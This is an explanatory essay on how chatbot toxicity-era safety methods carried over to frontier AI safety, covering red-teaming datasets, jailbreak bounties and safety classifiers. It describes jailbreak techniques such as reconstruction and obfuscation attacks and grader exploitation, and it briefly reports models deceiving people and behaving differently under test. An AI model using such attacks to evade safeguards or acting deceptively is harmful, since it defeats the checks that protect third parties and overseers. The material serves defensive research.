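# Which chatbot toxicity techniques carried over to frontier AI safety

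## Offensive chatbots and the methods built to stop them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. From about 2016 to 2021, the toxicity era, chatbot safety researchers mostly tried to stop these programs from producing insults, slurs and other offensive language. Frontier model safety, which later developed around the most capable AI models, aims to prevent severe harm, whether from people misusing a model or from the model itself acting badly. Its researchers also filter messages, attack their own systems to find weaknesses and train models to decline requests. Much of this resembles the older work, but not every method descends from it.

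Toxicity-era researchers repeatedly referred to the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company removed it within 24 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) reported the next day that users had led Tay to deny the Holocaust and abuse a female game developer. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported that Tay also expressed support for Nazis and insulted women and black people.

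Accounts of what went wrong do not quite agree. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and said it had done "a lot of filtering" and stress tests before the launch. Ingram wrote that Microsoft had apparently set no automatic filter on racial slurs and common expletives, and that part of the problem was Tay's tendency to repeat what users told it. These accounts could both be true if the filters looked for something other than particular words, but Microsoft did not explain in the apology what the filters covered or what vulnerability the attackers had exploited. Researchers concluded from the episode that some people will try to make a public chatbot misbehave.

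### How a chatbot learns abuse

Microsoft expected Tay to improve by talking to the public, but this also let hostile users teach it to be offensive. Many later chatbots could be offensive without hostile users because they had been trained on plenty of abusive text before release.

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next word of a text, based on the words so far. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, describe how a team at Microsoft made a chatbot out of one. They treated a whole conversation as one long text and scored a reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words in turn:

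p(reply | history) = p(word 1 | history) × p(word 2 | history, word 1) × p(word 3 | history, words 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it assigns a high probability to the replies people actually gave. DialoGPT's training data, the texts it learned from, were 147 million exchanges written on the discussion site Reddit between 2005 and 2017. The formula doesn't measure decency, so if people on Reddit often answer a certain kind of comment with an insult, the model learns to predict an insult.

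Zhang and colleagues anticipated offensive output, so they removed exchanges whose reply matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and excluded many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that were likely to contain offensive material. They still withheld the code that generates replies, "owing to occasional toxic outputs".

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) documents some of what the blocklist missed. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, labelled 2,000 Reddit threads and chatbots' replies to them. Among the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to harmless comments. The researchers suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply, so the replies come largely from sympathisers. DialoGPT had picked up the pattern and was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as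 with a harmless one. Only about 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. The filter had removed the swearing, but a good deal of offensive content remained because a reply like "I agree" contains no words for a blocklist to match.

Facebook first trained its chatbot BlenderBot on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. It then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of conversations that crowdworkers had written to show personality, empathy and knowledge. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic detector of offensive language on human writing from both sources. It flagged 16.5% of the Reddit replies and 3.9% of the replies in one of the crowdworker sets, whose writers had been told to avoid toxic language. In crowdworker-style chat, fine-tuning on the cleaner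 data cut the share of BlenderBot's own replies that the detector flagged from 8.1% to 1.8%.

### What counted as offensive

All of these percentages depend on what people consider offensive. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, a project led from Facebook, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether a message was "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online." If it wasn't, it counted as offensive. The researchers wanted to catch many kinds of unacceptable message without imposing their own definition, and they specified a stranger met online to suggest a public forum.

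Almost any fluent speaker can apply this test of manners, but people apply it differently. Baheti and colleagues used a different wording (toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a group or person) and gave each thread to five crowdworkers. Pairs of workers agreed on a label 83% of the time. Their agreement was only 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. Most messages are plainly harmless, so the 83% figure makes agreement look stronger than it was.

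Context matters too. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is a friendly thing to write, Dinan and colleagues point out, unless it answers the question "Should I hurt myself?" By 2021 some of the same researchers were working with a broader notion of harm. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, distinguish three failures:

- The Instigator (Tay) effect: the chatbot itself produces harmful content.
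- The Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect: the chatbot goes along with harmful content from the user. The name comes from an early program that handed people's phrases back to them.
- The Impostor effect: the chatbot gives unsafe advice where safety is at stake.

One example of the Impostor effect comes from a test of Apple's assistant Siri. A person taking the opioid OxyContin asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking until ten was fine. The possible harm was recorded as death, although the exchange contained no rude language.

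### Classifiers, thresholds and false alarms

Nobody can read millions of messages, so researchers trained safety classifiers, models that sort messages or whole exchanges into safe and unsafe. A classifier usually produces a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which the message counts as unsafe. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) used scores between 0 and 1 from Perspective, a Google service for spotting abusive comments, and counted 0.5 or more as toxic. When they fed a small version of BlenderBot with comments from the politics board of the forum 4chan, about 8% of its replies were toxic by this measure. Well over half of those toxic replies answered non-toxic comments, partly because those were more common. The model gave toxic replies to 11% of toxic comments and 7% of the others.

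With a lower threshold a classifier catches more, and it also raises more false alarms, harmless messages that it marks as unsafe. Two numbers describe the trade. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. F1 combines them into one score from 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The first classifier that Dinan and colleagues built in 2019 had a precision of 85.3 and a recall of 81.5 on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, for an F1 of 83.4. In a batch of 1,000 comments, 100 of them offensive, it would flag about 96, 14 of them wrongly, and miss about 18 offensive ones. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a program that labeled every comment safe would be 90% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

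The result also depends on how rare the bad messages are. If only 100 of 100,000 messages are offensive, the same classifier, with the same rate of errors on harmless text, still catches about 82 of them but raises some 1,560 false alarms. Anyone who screens for something much rarer than rudeness has to accept that most flagged messages will be harmless or build a far more precise classifier.

### The four strategies of 2020

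Xu and colleagues, all at Facebook AI Research, grouped the methods of the time into four strategies and tested them on BlenderBot. They measured both how safe and how engaging the chatbot was, because one that always answers "I don't know how to respond" is inoffensive but useless for conversation.

Detecting unsafe messages involves adding a safety classifier without changing the chatbot itself. The classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's planned reply. If either looks unsafe, the system sends a canned response instead, such as a polite non-answer or a non sequitur that proposes a new subject. The chatbot and classifier together form a two-stage model. To get better training examples for the classifier, the team also paid people to provoke chatbots, which produced the bot-adversarial dialogue (BAD) dataset.

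Generating safer messages means changing the chatbot itself, which is useful partly because anyone who downloads a model can delete a separate classifier. The team filtered the training data, blocked listed words while the model generated a reply, and trained it with labels so that they could later ask for safe answers. They also replaced the replies in offensive training exchanges with canned ones, so that the chatbot would learn to give those by itself. They called this "baked-in" safety.

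The strategy of avoiding sensitive topics screens conversations by subject, not tone. The topics were politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and sex and relationships. A classifier trained on Reddit forums about these subjects recognised them, and the system could then send a canned response. The reasoning was that a polite chatbot can still upset people over religion or hurt them with bad medical advice. Of the four strategies, this one seems most similar to a filter for questions about weapons, although it was meant to keep a chatbot from handling sensitive subjects badly, not to keep knowledge from people.

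The team again used labels to reduce gender bias. They labeled each training example by whether the reply contained female-gendered words, male-gendered words, both or neither, then used the "neither" label when the chatbot was in use. This method affected only words on a fixed list that treated gender as binary, a limit the researchers acknowledged.

### Two problems with less visible harm

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause severe harm, such as designing a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Deception means that a model misleads people about its actions, reasons or aims. The crowdworkers of 2019 were not looking for either. By 2023 the scope had widened. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, still began its list of risks with toxicity but ended it with malicious use and AI agents, which are models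 that carry out tasks for a user. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Offensive language usually harms the person reading it or a group it insults. The victims of a dangerous capability are third parties who never see the conversation, and there could be a great many of them, while the person reading may welcome the response. The harm is also harder to undo, because a company cannot take back a working method once somebody has learned it. It can delete an abusive post and apologise, though screenshots of Tay's posts remained after the originals were gone.

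The harm is also hard to recognize from the text alone. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an account of an expert assessment, AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help fix failed experiments, but it is quite uncertain how much this raises the real-world risk, because making such weapons also involves practical obstacles. An answer about a failed experiment reads like ordinary help with chemistry or biology. Recognizing the harm would often take a specialist, and a crowdworker with the 2019 question could easily pass the answer.

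Deception is even harder to label, because even a specialist may not be able to recognize it from the text alone. "I ran the tests and they passed" reads the same whether or not it is true, so a labeller has to know what the model did. Baheti and colleagues noted that a comment they labelled safe might still be misleading, but left that out for simplicity. Deception harms people who rely on the model, including the developers who decide whether to release it, and the severity depends on what the false statement hides. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the same assessment, reports early signs of deception in frontier models and says that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A clean test result may then be a poor guide to what the model does afterwards, and testing can also miss dangerous capabilities.

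### Four grades of transfer

A method from the toxicity era can stand in one of four relations to frontier model safety.

| Grade | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | Later developers took over the same data, code or design. | The later work names the data or code it used, or cites the design it followed. |
| Adaptation | They took over a method and changed a working part, such as what it looks for or what it does on finding it. | A documented link, and a change that one can point to. |
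| Resemblance | The two methods work alike, but nobody has shown descent. | A matching mechanism, with no citation, shared material or statement that connects them. |
| Abandonment | Developers stopped using the method for the new problem. | Proof of earlier use, and a later statement, test or replacement. Silence is not enough. |

The BAD dataset clearly adapted the 2019 work. In 2019, people attacked a classifier by writing offensive messages that it would miss. Xu and colleagues cited that design, wrote that they were generalising it, and had people attack the chatbot instead. Emily Dinan and Jason Weston were authors of both papers, but that is weaker evidence than the explicit citation, since people sometimes change their minds between projects.

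Deng and colleagues extend the line from these two papers to the red teaming of large language models, in which developers deliberately attack a system to find its failures before others do. But the order of works in their survey reflects how they saw the field, and later developers may have got the idea elsewhere. "Build it, break it, fix it" was a scheme for writing secure programs before Dinan and colleagues borrowed it for chatbots, so a laboratory that attacks its own models today could have learned to do so from computer security without reading a paper about offensive chatbots.

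## Conversations in which people attack the model

In its original form, "build it, break it, fix it" was a contest in which programmers wrote software, other people looked for security holes in it, and the programmers closed them. Dinan and colleagues put a safety classifier in place of the software and crowdworkers in place of the attackers. Their loop had four steps:

1. Build: the team trained their first classifier on Wikipedia comments.
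2. Break: crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped the classifier would mark as safe. They saw its verdict at once and had two tries at each point, so a failed try told them something about its weaknesses. The points carried no money.
3. Fix: the team trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments and the messages that had got through.
4. Repeat: workers attacked again, and from then on a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the newest one.

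The team ran three rounds and collected 1,000 successful attacks in each. For comparison, they asked workers to write another 3,000 offensive messages without having to fool a classifier.

A word from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the messages from this ordinary collection, 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. When swearing no longer got through, workers turned to negation, figures of speech and allusions. The word "not" appeared in 9.8% of third-round attacks, compared with 2.8% of the ordinary messages. One attack used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Attacks also became harder to write, and workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

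The team tested the classifiers on attacks held back from training, mixed with nine times as many harmless messages. The classifier trained on all three rounds of attacks reached an F1 of 67.6. One trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages reached 41.8, and the original classifier scored 0.

The original classifier, which had scored 83 on Wikipedia comments, could only score zero here, because an attack entered the collection only if that classifier had marked it as safe. Its recall on these messages is therefore zero, and so is its F1. The fair comparison is between 67.6 and 41.8, though 67.6 somewhat overstates that classifier's performance, because workers had aimed every attack in the test at earlier classifiers.

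When workers did get to attack that final classifier, the team also gave them, for the first time, a conversation to continue, and their average score rose back to 2.89. "Reading the menu doesnt count" is harmless on its own but rude as a reply to someone who has just said they love to read. The final classifier also mistakenly flagged more harmless text. On the Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 82 to 86, but its precision fell from 85 to 71. In a batch of 1,000 comments with 100 offensive ones, it would raise about 35 false alarms instead of 14.

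### From the classifier to the chatbot

Dinan and colleagues ended by suggesting the loop for models that write text. Xu and colleagues tried this a year later with bot-adversarial dialogue. A worker chatted with a bot over 14 turns and tried to goad it into saying something unsafe. As the chat went on, the worker marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed what share of the population would object. Three other workers then checked the labels.

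The dataset has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. Workers labelled about 40% of the messages as offensive, and bots had written a third of those. The bot said something offensive in roughly four out of five dialogues. The team used ten chatbots, including one they had deliberately set to be hostile, so that rate isn't the failure rate of any particular chatbot.

About a third of offensive messages drew an offensive reply from the bot, compared with 12.9% of inoffensive ones. But existing classifiers already caught plain insults, so the team learned little from these exchanges. The team rewrote the workers' instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics instead of profanity, then used a statistical model to separate the effects of instructions, practice and self-selection on the workers' success.

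The new instructions roughly doubled the odds that a worker would mark the bot's reply as unsafe (odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The workers themselves wrote fewer offensive messages. But when the people who checked the labels judged the same replies, the odds rose by only about a fifth. Workers may have been too generous in judging whether their own attempts had succeeded.

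Practice helped workers elicit unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, which Xu and colleagues attributed to workers finding the weak spots of the bot they were talking to. The odds also rose by 3% to 4% with each further task a worker completed. Self-selection helped too, because the workers who came back for more tasks had already done better than others on their first. The team concluded that conversations should be long enough for a worker to find a strategy that works, and that it is useful to let people repeat the task because good attackers tend to stay.

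### The same method on larger models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adapted the method in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) name the BAD paper as one of the two most similar to theirs, apart from their own earlier work. They also followed it in giving workers a short list of example topics and otherwise leaving them free.

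The main change was that at each turn the system showed the worker two possible replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a failure and produced a comparison. The team used these comparisons to train a preference model, which scores any reply for harmlessness. The attacks could then be used to train the chatbot itself as well as a filter around it. The team didn't define "harmful" and left that judgment to the workers, much as Dinan and colleagues had done with "offensive".

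Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. They collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from about 50 people. Xu and colleagues had also seen good attackers come back in their own study. Payment by the task rewards speed, and some workers did poor work, reusing a template that asked for one insulting term after another and changing only the target and the first letter. Ganguli's team repeated its analysis, accounting for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, and the main results held.

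They tested four types of model, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Type of model | How the team made it | What happened under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | They showed a language model one example conversation, so that it would act as an assistant. | No clear change with size. |
| Prompted | They showed it 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. | Little or no harder to attack than the plain model. |
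| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and the preference model picked out the two least harmful. | The hardest to attack overall, though often because its replies were evasive. |
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | They trained the prompted model towards replies that the preference model scored highly. | Harder to attack as it grew, judged by the harmlessness score. |

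The result for the prompted model is a good argument for testing with live attackers. In the company's earlier tests, which used fixed prompts, the 14 examples made models noticeably less toxic. That benefit almost disappeared against people who could adapt to the model's replies.

The RLHF result needs more caution than it usually gets. The trend with size appears in the harmlessness score, which the team had trained these models to do well on, but the workers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend. Those ratings are not very reliable either. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, their chance-corrected agreement with the original worker on how well each had succeeded was only 0.32, rising to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure.

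### Why chemistry needed another kind of judge

Poor agreement among crowdworkers is a nuisance when the subject is rudeness, but they are still the right people to ask. Dinan and colleagues had asked only whether a message was acceptable between strangers. If most ordinary readers object to a message, it is unacceptable in that sense, and a specialist could not show otherwise.

In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, some workers asked the models for help with making bombs or methamphetamine. Judging whether such instructions would work takes knowledge of weapons and chemistry, and the team didn't know how to rate the replies without it. They also didn't know which workers, if any, had that knowledge, so they suggested bringing in specialist organisations. Other harms went untested; for instance, no worker tried to get the models to write a harmful program, though their training data included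 computer code.

A fluent, detailed answer to a forbidden question may be wrong, even though the crowdworker who gets it will naturally count the attack as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, can damage the model's answers. With two jailbreaks that disguised both the question and the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Some attacks do much less damage than others, so a safety team can't rely on the answers being bad.

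The companies worry most about novices who want to make a weapon and who, like the crowdworkers, can't tell a correct procedure from one that only sounds plausible. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) infer from this that a novice would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the many questions that come up along the way. They therefore set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful questions in a domain.

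They illustrate the point with a process of many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If every step needs such an answer and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that independence is the weak assumption. Somebody who finds a trick that works on one question will try it on the next, and a universal jailbreak is a trick that keeps working. So it makes sense to pay attackers for getting answers to a whole set of questions rather than for a single bad reply, the unit that BAD counted.

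### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's rules for its more capable models require measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the models' abilities with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Crowdworkers who spend a few minutes on a conversation are a poor stand-in for persistent attackers. Sharma and colleagues instead used a bug bounty, a computer security practice in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. They ran it with HackerOne, which organises such programmes.

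About 800 people applied. The team invited 405 of them based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment, and 183 actively participated. The participants included university professors, contractors with experience of attacking language models, and newcomers. The team gave them ten CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. It paid $95,000 in total. The team estimated from usage logs and participants' estimates that the effort took 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

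Neither the participants nor a panel of chemists decided what counted as a success. The team used a rubric, a marking scheme, which language models wrote and applied:

1. A model without safety training answered each of the ten questions.
2. A language model drew up a list of the key information that these answers usually contained.
3. Another model checked how much of the list appeared in the answer that the attacker had obtained.
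4. If the answer scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's average, the question counted as answered.

Participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. That is more help than a real novice would get.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although the prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. In the better reports, some participants reworded a question until it was close to harmless, and others got the model to write at such length that the answer picked up points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the safeguards. The rubric also measures how closely an answer resembles what an unguarded model writes, so an answer that repeats that model's mistake about a step still gets the point.

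The defence did less well in a public challenge shortly afterwards. In one week of February 2025, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000 for jailbreaks that were universal or nearly universal, or that worked in combination. Anthropic then raised the top reward to $25,000 for a further private round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

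Cunningham and colleagues changed the design again. Sharma and colleagues had noted that they paid participants as soon as an answer reached half the unguarded model's detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger. The new programme set eight questions, offered up to $35,000, and added a 5% bonus for each further answer with at least three quarters of that detail. It paid less for partial successes and more for universal ones. The team also gave participants old questions and their rubrics for practice, and found that this improved the reports.

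They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, per thousand queries. The final system had one in about 198,000 queries, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. An earlier design had 13 in 695,000. The final system's lower rate is weak evidence of improvement because it rests on a single discovery. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would have occurred by chance about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards had also changed between the two tests.

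A more serious limit is that a bounty shows what one group could find for the money on offer, and a better-equipped group may find more. Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty participants attacking an intermediate version of their system found no single jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the bounty, though, found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

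### What is left of the 2019 loop

Attackers found that they could get past the older safeguards by making the question and the answer each look harmless when read alone. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the two together. This resembles what happened in 2019, when workers got past a classifier by using the context of a conversation and Dinan and colleagues responded in much the same way. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges, all from attackers whose work had never been used to train a classifier, which guards against favouring a classifier that has merely learned the habits of particular people.

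The bounty's documented link to earlier work is weaker than the link between BAD and the 2022 work. Its payment and reporting arrangements come from computer security. Five people, including Ethan Perez and Jared Kaplan, co-wrote both the 2022 and 2025 papers, so experience probably carried over, but that overlap alone is not enough to conclude that the bounty descends from BAD.

OpenAI has arrived at a very similar design. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. In April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the top reward. In July, OpenAI announced in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) that the scheme would become a continuing private programme, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme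 invites people from a list of trusted specialists in attacking models on biology and also takes applications.

These participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 programmes covered every prompt, reply and finding. The companies have dropped the open release of data that toxicity-era researchers valued. Dinan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues made their data public so that others could train on it, and Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks too, after weighing the risk that somebody would use them to train a more harmful model. That risk is modest for a collection of insults, but a collection of working jailbreaks, together with the answers they produced about weapons, would be dangerous in itself. Because the companies keep this material secret, outsiders can't check the grading or reuse the attacks to test another company's model.

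Government institutes now also take part as attackers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI for red teaming various versions of their system. They don't say whether the experts who broke the intermediate version came from these organisations. The acknowledgement is only slight evidence of what the institutes do, but it shows that the company let them, as well as the paid participants, attack its safeguards.

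Open contests also continue. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies, this time working as agents. An agent can cause harm through its actions, such as sending out a private file, and a judge can sometimes confirm that from a log without specialist knowledge of a field like chemistry.

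## Classifiers that screen messages

Facebook's researchers gathered the attacks in BAD to train and test safety classifiers. Xu and colleagues used these classifiers in two-stage models built around BlenderBot, which sent a canned response whenever the classifier flagged the user's message or the chatbot's draft reply. The chatbot then continued the conversation with the canned response in its history. Because the classifier is separate from the chatbot, developers can substitute a better one without retraining the chatbot. Xu and colleagues swapped classifiers several times to measure how much safety each one added.

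### One chatbot, four levels of protection

The test used 180 adversarial conversations kept out of the training data. Each version of the chatbot wrote the next reply, and three people judged it.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies | Unacceptable replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 55.0% | 81 |
| With the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 39 |
| With a better classifier | 87.2% | 23 |
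| With a classifier also trained on BAD | 94.4% | 10 |

The better classifier learned from the same labelled messages as the 2019 one. Xu and colleagues think it did better because it was first trained on Reddit conversations. The worst failures decreased the most. The judges thought most people would object to 22 of the unprotected chatbot's replies, but to only one from the version trained on BAD.

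The rise from 87.2% to 94.4% probably overstates BAD's advantage a little, since only that classifier had trained on the kind of attack used in the test. The crowdworkers had also written their side of each conversation beforehand, so they could not see what the new classifier blocked and adapt. Ganguli and colleagues later found that a safeguard that did well on fixed prompts hardly hindered live attackers.

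Xu and colleagues also measured how much classifiers improved when they could see the whole conversation. On the BAD test set, classifiers that had never trained on BAD reached an F1 of about 61. Training on BAD with only the latest message visible raised this to 78.3, and adding the earlier messages raised it to 80.8. The attack data helped much more than the context, perhaps because many of the messages were offensive on their own.

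The classifier trained on BAD also interrupted harmless conversations less. The chatbot with the 2019 classifier changed the subject in 4.9% of its replies when people chatted normally. The better classifier cut this to 2.6%, and the one trained on BAD cut it to 0.3%. Most of these interruptions were presumably false alarms, as nobody was trying to provoke the chatbot. Unlike a change of threshold, a better classifier can reduce both missed messages and false alarms.

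### Rare harms and written policies

OpenAI had to screen its customers' varied traffic for more kinds of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier the company built for this. The classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate labels for some of the most severe forms, but it had no category for weapons.

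Much of the content the team wanted to detect was rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so people labelling random messages would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones. The team used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. They selected some messages at random, some that scored as likely violations, and some with the most uncertain scores. About 40% of the messages chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

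Where the team still had too few examples, they had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write some. They also used artificial examples to correct specific mistakes. An early classifier had rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful, so the team wrote templates that applied the same insult to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket, which forced the classifier to learn from the whole sentence. After the team added 69,000 of these examples, the classifier's score for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. But adding a lot of unchecked artificial text made the classifier worse.

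In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to screen conversations against a list of forbidden categories written in ordinary language. Operators can rewrite this policy without retraining the model. The model receives separate instructions for judging users' messages and chatbots' replies. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, but the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

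Llama Guard's category for illegal weapons included explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons. On prompts in this category, it scored 0.798 on the same measure, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.035 and Perspective 0.054. Random guessing would have scored about 0.02. The comparison was not entirely fair, because neither of the older tools had a weapons category, but it shows how a toxicity classifier would have performed if a company had reused it for this purpose. Llama Guard's result is uncertain because only 166 of its roughly 14,000 labelled prompts concerned weapons, and the team kept only about a quarter of the data for testing.

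Llama Guard directly reuses attack data that Ganguli and colleagues released in 2022, and it adapts earlier message screening. To build it, Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from those attacks, generated new replies, and had Meta's own red team label the results. They also cite Dinan and colleagues on the need to check what a chatbot writes as well as what its users write.

### Rules that produce the training data

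Active learning works when the harm sometimes appears in ordinary traffic. Serious attempts to get help with CBRN weapons are presumably much rarer than hateful threats, and an ordinary labeller might not recognise one. Sharma and colleagues needed training data that didn't depend on finding real cases. They started from a constitution, a set of written rules about what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, forbidden topics included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted topics included high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

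The rules then guided the production of examples:

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions covering both sides of the constitution, and answers to them.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. A language model with descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote further attacks.
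5. The team added a large pool of harmless text and trained the classifiers on everything.

Each example gets its label from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to judge thousands of chemistry answers one at a time. When a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new data. But mistakes in the rules carry over into the training data, and the classifier may miss methods outside the knowledge of the model that writes the examples.

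The permitted side is meant to prevent false alarms. A classifier that had seen only dangerous chemistry could easily learn that all chemistry is dangerous, as OpenAI's early classifier had learned to treat the name of a group as hateful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a similarly built, openly available classifier, argues against relying on categories alone: "A taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary." A category such as cyber abuse contains both attacks and legitimate work on defending against them. HaloGuard's rules therefore also list uses that the classifier should not flag, including journalism, support for victims and historical discussion.

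### Stopping an answer midway

Xu and colleagues' classifier read a complete draft before the user saw any of it. Modern chatbots show long answers as they write them, and users would notice the delay if a classifier had to wait for the end. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained one classifier for the user's input and another that follows the output token by token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

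After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't take back what the user has already read, so one high score is enough to end the answer even if later scores would have been low. To match this, the team gradually changed the training so that the prediction became the highest score so far:

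p(harmful | tokens 1 to t) = the largest score at any token up to t

The classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. One bug bounty report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had fired.

To see what each layer contributed, the team replayed a sample of the bounty participants' attacks against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because participants had often changed the meaning of the forbidden question to get past the classifiers, so even a model that didn't refuse wouldn't give the forbidden answer. At least for these attacks, the classifiers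 added far more protection than the model's own training.

The system in the bounty had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. In tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to produce answers. A version of the improved system with the broader CBRN rules refused more, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

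### Reading the question with the answer

Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design further and found two kinds of attack that exploit the separation between its input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a question through something innocent, such as a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". An output classifier that doesn't receive the user's instructions may misclassify the disguised answer as a recipe.

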